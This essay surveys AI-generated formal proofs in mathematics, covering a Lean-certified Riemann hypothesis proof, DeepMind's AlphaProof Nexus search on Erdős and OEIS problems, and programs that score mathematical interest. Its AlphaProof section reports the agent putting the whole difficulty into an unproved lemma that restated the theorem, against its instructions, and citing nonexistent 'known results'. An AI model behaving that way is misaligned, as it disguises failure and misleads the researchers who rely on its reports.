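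By Thurston's standard, the Riemann certificate supplied very little. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying soon after the announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao had made a point close to Thurston's in September, when he warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances (Tao, 2026). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were and placed the Riemann proof last.

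But the certificate does make the theorem usable. Every published result that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" has lost its condition, and nobody had to understand the proof for that to happen. One example is Robin's inequality. If σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, then for every n above 5,040,

$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \log\log n$$

For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the right side is about 39,878. Mathematicians already knew that this inequality was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Maier reports that volunteers joined Alpöge's proof to an existing formalization of that equivalence, and that the combined proof passed comparator.

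Someone who wants to prove a similar theorem about another function can't just cite the Riemann hypothesis. They need to know which steps of its proof would still work. But McBurnett reports that within ten days, Axiom had extended the method to families of number fields, assuming three published theorems. So a proof can be generalized before anyone has explained it well, at least when AI systems can work from the code, though the extension alone doesn't explain what made it possible.

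### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining it to colleagues, looking for mistakes, simplifying the argument and using the result elsewhere, and that a written proof alone is not enough. They were criticizing program verification, and imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program to a verifier and comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would want to read such a proof or discuss it with friends, so the three thought it could not earn the same trust.

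As they predicted, nobody read the Riemann proof, which is about 850 times as long as the one they imagined and has almost no comments in its code. They thought this would prevent people from believing it, but experts accepted the theorem in a day. A major proof usually takes months to check, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

There was still a social process, but people examined the statement and the software instead of the argument. Experts had argued over Mathlib's definitions, programmers had written competing kernels and tried to break each other's, and dozens of volunteers repeated the compilation. A mathematician who trusts the certificate relies on all of this work. Most readers of a published theorem also rely on other people's checking, since few go through the proof.

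On the same day, Ravi Vakil, at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people had found problems with the help of AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then formalized the draft and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Vakil had posted the draft a year earlier than planned, so the human readers had not finished. But here the traditional process was much slower than the formal one at finding out whether the proof worked.

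The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the proof, still requires that a solution be published, then withstand at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance, according to 澎湃科技's summary of its rules. On November 22 the institute still listed the problem as unsolved.

### Certainty first, explanation later

Mathematicians less troubled by this can reply that it is better to know a theorem is true before spending years explaining it. Hales, who spent more than a decade getting the Kepler conjecture formally checked, values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization, and an unexplained proof already provides both.

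A formal proof also makes explanation safer. Anyone may rewrite any part of it, and Lean will reject the mistakes. The first week after the announcement shows how useful this is. Figures from Jay and from Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, give the following picture:

| Version | Date | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | November 20 | 17.5 million |
| Trimmed by volunteers | November 26 | 13.7 million |
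| Anthropic's readable edition | November 25 | 478,000, of which about 300,000 are code |
| Anthropic's compact edition | November 25 | 113,000, of which about 76,000 are code |

One group of volunteers had found that deleting unused code would save only about 8 percent. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic instead rewrote the whole proof with Claude. The compact edition's five theorems are identical to the originals, and Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages at the original's ratio of code to prose. That is not much longer than Masullo's draft, which people did read.

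The shortening then stalled. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, found on November 27 that the readable edition was still about 480,000 lines long after more than 2,000 further changes. He thinks shortening it much more will take a bigger idea, and he doesn't find the new proof elegant. Length is also a poor measure of how well a proof explains its result. The readable edition, which has four times as much code as the compact one, is the one with a guide for human readers.

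AI systems may eventually write good explanations too, but so far they are much better at proving theorems. McBurnett quotes Tao's judgment that AI's record on exposition is "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. The first theorem in one of the unpublished prose versions starts with the observation that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof".

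At present, researchers have more incentive to prove a theorem first than to explain the proof afterward. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that researchers had begun using Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing a proof that others can follow. Alpöge says he intends to write a proper account, but an author who already has the credit has less reason to finish one.

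People also come to understand a proof by checking it by hand, and they lose this benefit when a kernel does the checking. In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman recalls that his teachers challenged his arguments even when they had no real doubt about the result, to make him understand it. A referee who spends months looking for gaps in a proof usually learns how it works, but nobody learned any number theory from con-leche's three-minute check. Mathematicians can still study a proof that Lean has accepted, but they will need a reason other than finding out whether it is correct.

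### Two results that people could absorb

AI-generated proofs do not have to be this hard to understand. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that for large n, no arrangement gives many more pairs than a suitable square grid. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. Its new argument is short, and number theorists already knew the theory behind it.

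In August, Anthropic announced a result about the zeta function. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the relevant zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2 percent. According to Anthropic, a staff member with no mathematical training had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. On a second attempt, about 60 copies of the model worked for a day and a half and found the new bound by combining several earlier papers.

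The central idea is to build a quadratic form, an expression like 3x² − y², in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones. Claude then used an inequality that gets a count from two averages. A simple inequality of this kind is that if the numbers λ₁, λ₂ and so on have a positive sum, and p of them are positive, then

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \cdots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \cdots}$$

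For 3, 2 and −1, the right side is 16/14, which is more than 1, so at least two of the numbers must be positive. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, restated the proof in a short note for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper.

When the 67.2 percent bound appeared, Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Three months later, Alpöge's proof put all of these zeros on the line, which made the bound obsolete. Number theorists can still learn the August argument in full and try it on functions that the November proof does not cover.

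## Who decides which theorems and definitions are worth pursuing?

Lean cannot measure how interesting a theorem is. It accepts the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and it also accepts 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and so on forever. A program can easily make a trivial statement look more impressive. For example, in *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote a short script that generated and verified an equation involving π, the golden ratio φ, the Gamma function Γ and the zeta function ζ.

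The left side is Γ(1/2)²/π, which equals 1, plus the product of three factors, e^(iπ) + 2, φ² − φ and −2ζ(0), each of which also equals 1. The right side is the exponential of the infinite sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which is log 2, so the right side equals 2 and the theorem is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Li and colleagues also prove, in an idealized model, that even a perfect checker gives no information about which mathematics is valuable. Suppose one group of mathematicians cares only about primes and another only about triangles. Lean accepts the same proofs for both groups, so a system can learn what either group values only from examples, such as the papers that group has published.

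Published examples cover only a share α of the theorems people would value. In the hardest cases Li and colleagues construct, a system that produces only finitely many trivial theorems can find at most α/2 of the valuable ones, while a system that may produce trivial theorems forever can find up to 1 − α/2. If α is 0.2, those limits are 10 and 90 percent. The trivial theorems' share of the output can shrink toward zero, but the model has no time limit, so it doesn't predict how many a real system would produce in a year.

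### Questions, conjectures and definitions

Mathematicians have to choose which questions to ask. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture mattered because mathematicians had cared about the question since Paul Erdős posed it in 1946.

They also have to decide which conjectures to believe, since this determines whether they look for a proof or a counterexample. Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power, and similarly for other exponents. His conjecture stood for two centuries, until a computer search found that

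$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.$$

Lean can check this equation in an instant, but it could not have warned anyone that the conjecture was false.

Unlike theorems, definitions are neither true nor false. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) give place notation as an early example of a good definition. Writing 999 as a row of ones takes 999 symbols. With names for ten and a hundred, it takes 27, nine each for the hundreds, tens and ones. Definitions built on other definitions save far more. One item in Mathlib would take about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols to write out in full.

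A definition can also reorganize a field, as Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen's condensed sets did. The real numbers have a usual notion of closeness, but they can also be given one in which no two numbers are close. The map that sends each number to itself is continuous from the second version to the first, and it matches their members one to one. In ordinary algebra, such a map would make the two versions equivalent, but here they are different, so standard algebraic tools fail. Scholze and Clausen instead describe a space by the continuous maps into it from a family of test spaces. The difference between the two versions then becomes an object in its own right, and the algebraic tools work again. Lean can check proofs that use the old definition, but it does not produce new definitions.

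### DeepMind's search for proofs

People had already chosen the questions and definitions for the first large test of whether AI can solve open problems by searching for formal proofs. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus system on 353 statements from a catalog of Erdős's problems. It solved nine of them and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

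The user gives the system a Lean file that ends in `sorry` and marks the parts the system may edit. In the basic version, several copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately. Each copy edits the file, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. If the proof is still incomplete at the end of a session, the copy writes notes for the next session.

The full version can also send gaps to AlphaProof, and its agents share a database of unfinished proofs. Lean cannot identify the most promising one, so even within a single proof, something else has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. A cheaper model compares seven unfinished proofs at a time for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these comparisons into ratings like those of chess players, and agents usually continue from a highly rated proof.

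One of the solved problems, from 1970, asks for an infinite set of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger ones. The set must also be fairly dense, with at least some fixed multiple of √N members up to every large N. The agent built it from blocks that lie far apart:

- Within a block, every number is between P and 1.1P. If b and c are larger than a, then b + c is more than 2a but at most 2.2a, so a cannot divide it.
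- Each block has its own odd prime, which divides all the block's members and leaves remainder 1 when it divides any member of a later block. If a is in the block and b or c is in a later one, b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2, so a cannot divide it.

Several papers had made partial progress on this problem. After the team published the solution, it emerged that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would also have worked.

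Each of the nine solved Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the 344 failures. The team used the full version for the original search and later tried the basic version on the same nine problems. The basic version solved all of them, usually for less money, though the full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder ones. Because the comparison covered only problems the full version had solved, it could not show whether the basic version would have solved any others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic version with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

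When the agent failed, it had often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when its instructions forbade this. Other attempts relied on "known results" that turned out not to exist. A reader could miss either fault in an ordinary proof, but in Lean each left a `sorry`. These failures also show that the agent lacked an intermediate statement that would make the problem easier.

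The search also exposed misstated problems. Two Erdős problems referred to the "density" of a set without specifying which kind. After the agent found proofs for one reading, people corrected the statements, and the agent solved the corrected versions. It also solved one of Ben Green's problems for real-valued functions, but Green told the team he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it worked.

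### Who made the lists?

Thomas Bloom maintains the catalog of more than 1,200 problems that Erdős and his collaborators posed. By February 2026, volunteers had written 353 statements from it in Lean, and the team tried to solve them all. The sample therefore favors problems that are easy to state in Lean. Mathematicians value the catalog largely because they trust Erdős's taste. Yet two of the nine solved statements are variants of the listed problems, and someone other than Erdős posed one of those two.

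An AI model made some of the choices for the OEIS. The team started with 2,649 conjectures from the encyclopedia and asked Gemini to pick 500 that were mathematically interesting, not trivial, not famous, and suitable for automatic proof. Eight later dropped out for technical reasons, leaving 492. Because Gemini chose problems partly for their suitability for automatic proof, the 9 percent success rate may not apply to the rest of the list. *OEIS Open* reports that by August a simpler agent had solved 147 of the same 492 conjectures at $50 each, and estimates that the best models would solve about 216 at $200 each.

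A problem can stay open because it is hard or because few people have tried it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the Erdős problems that AI solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. One of these problems had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's Olympiad team. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that "open" is only a label in a database. In one screening of 700 problems with that label, the 13 successes included solutions that the AI had found in the literature.

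*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a stricter test, with 68 open problems chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty, and a limit of $300 for each. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Counting the failures, each solution cost about $10,000, which is cheap for an important result. The paper notes that the benchmark tests solving problems, not finding them, and that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems.

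Programs can ask questions too. AlphaProof Nexus proved a conjecture about networks that Graffiti, an automated conjecturing program, had posed in 1996.

### Programs that score interest

Researchers have been trying to automate the choice of which theorems and definitions to pursue since the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's program AM explored elementary set theory and number theory using 243 hand-written rules of thumb. Its best-known discoveries, such as prime numbers, were concepts mathematicians already valued.

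The program HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues described in 2000, built new concepts from old ones with a small set of rules. For example, one rule takes "z times x is y" and requires only that some such z exists, which gives "x divides y". Another counts the possible values of x, which gives the number of divisors of y. Fixing that number at 2 gives the primes. HR then scored its concepts. In a later reconstruction, two of its measures are the share of known examples that fit a concept and 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build it. For the numbers from 1 to 10, primes score 4/10 and 1/3.

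Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, use a language model to evolve measures of how interesting a concept is. In their system, EvoAbstract, the model writes short programs that score concepts, and each program guides a series of one-minute explorations. The model then tries to improve on the most successful programs. A discovery counts only if it is one of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook.

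Starting from basic arithmetic, random exploration found 4.4 of these on average. Exploration guided by the best of HR's measures found 8.6, and exploration guided by the best evolved programs found about 24. The explorations sometimes reached prime numbers, but by then they had accumulated so many other concepts that they could do little with the primes. The test counts only rediscovered concepts, so a program would get no credit for inventing a better concept than any in the textbook.

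In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) studied which theorems Mathlib contributors single out. Contributors list the main results of a file, link some theorems from lists such as Freek Wiedijk's "100 theorems", and call others by name. Gangloff trained a simple statistical model to predict these choices from features of each theorem and its proof. Given one main result and one other theorem from the same field, the model ranked the main result higher 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It gave higher rankings to theorems with a long proof for a short statement, especially if the proof built on many layers of earlier results from several fields.

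| Work | What earns a high score | Where human judgment comes in |
|---|---|---|
| AM | satisfying hand-written heuristics | Lenat wrote the heuristics |
| HR | novelty, simplicity and similar qualities | its designers chose the measures |
| Minimo | being hard but provable for the current model | people chose the axioms |
| EvoAbstract | resembling concepts that led to textbook results | people wrote the textbook |
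| Aksenov and colleagues (a proposal) | a short statement with a huge proof, or definitions that save a lot of writing | Mathlib serves as the sample of human mathematics |
| Gangloff | resembling theorems that mathematicians single out | mathematicians made the selections |

Only Minimo's score involves no human judgment of what is interesting, and Minimo uses it to choose practice problems for a prover. The other five rely on human standards, though only Gangloff's model learns directly from what mathematicians single out.

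### Answering every question in a list

If a set of possible questions is small enough, nobody has to pick the interesting ones in advance. Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to try this in algebra. A magma is a set with an operation ⋄ that combines any two members into one, and a law is an equation that holds for all members, such as x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. The project's goal was to determine, for every pair of the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, whether the first law implies the second.

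Some cases are easy. The law x ⋄ y = z ⋄ w means that the operation always gives the same result, so it implies x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. But x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x does not imply (x ⋄ y) ⋄ z = x ⋄ (y ⋄ z). If x ⋄ y is the average of x and y, the order doesn't matter, but (0 ⋄ 0) ⋄ 4 is 2 and 0 ⋄ (0 ⋄ 4) is 1.

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants and their software had answered all 22,028,942 questions of this kind in Lean by April 14, 2025. About 37 percent of the implications are true. Only 10,657 of these needed a direct proof, because the rest follow by combining others. Most of the false ones have simple counterexamples, but perhaps two dozen needed delicate constructions. The hardest took months and about 4,000 lines of Lean to settle.

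People still chose what to search. A MathOverflow question inspired the project, and the organizers wanted a problem that suited volunteers and computers and was also of research interest. The limit of four operations was also a practical choice, because the 57,882 laws with exactly five would add more than three billion questions.

People also had to decide which answers deserved attention. Bolan and colleagues single out a few new structures as interesting, including "weak central groupoids". Every finite example they found has n² or 2n² members for some whole number n, but nobody has proved that this always holds. Lean had checked millions of answers by then, but its checks gave no indication that this pattern was more interesting than any other.

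### Prediction or understanding?

On one view, good theorems and definitions are those that later mathematics will need, and mathematical taste is the ability to predict which ones those are. An AI system could then learn taste from past examples. On another view, taste reflects what a community of people wants to understand, so it would change if their interests did.

Gangloff's results support only part of the first view. The model predicts fairly well which theorems people single out, but adding data on how often later proofs use them does not improve its predictions. This makes sense because people often value a theorem for its own sake rather than for proving other results. Hardly any proofs cite Fermat's Last Theorem, for example. For definitions, by contrast, later use is the best guide to which ones people value, but Gangloff could not predict that use from a definition's form.

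The model can also predict some of the curators' later choices. When trained on an earlier version of Mathlib's lists, it typically ranked the theorems that curators later added above 87 to 89 percent of the candidates. But many of these theorems were already well known, so the result is better evidence that the model can predict what curators will choose than that it can predict where research will go. It was much worse at predicting which results later papers would cite.

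The reasons people give for finding a problem interesting are evidence for the second view. *A Matter of Interest* (2025), a study of how people and language models judge problems, lists possible reasons that include usefulness for other problems, but also elegance, surprise and the chance to build intuition by playing with examples. Avigad and colleagues write that "Knowledge isn't worth having until it contributes to our understanding". They judge OpenAI's October release by that standard, calling some of its mathematics astonishing but most of the explanations impenetrable.

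Gangloff found no sign that algebraists and probabilists value different things, as one might expect if taste reflects a community's interests. Models trained separately on each field did no better than one trained on all of them, although individual authors had small, stable preferences. Preferences learned from Mathlib also partly carried over to two other proof assistants. These results could mean that some theorems are interesting to almost anyone, or only that mathematicians have similar educations. Gangloff acknowledges that a study of present-day mathematicians cannot fully separate these explanations.

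The disagreement will matter in practice if AI systems come to do most of the proving, because a definition could then shorten thousands of machine proofs without helping anyone understand them. On the first view, mathematicians should adopt such a definition, while on the second they would first want somebody to explain what it means.

For now, Gangloff suggests that an AI system exploring mathematics should keep a new definition provisionally and see what it makes possible. Mathematicians tested condensed sets in much the same way, partly through the theorem formalized in the Liquid Tensor Experiment.
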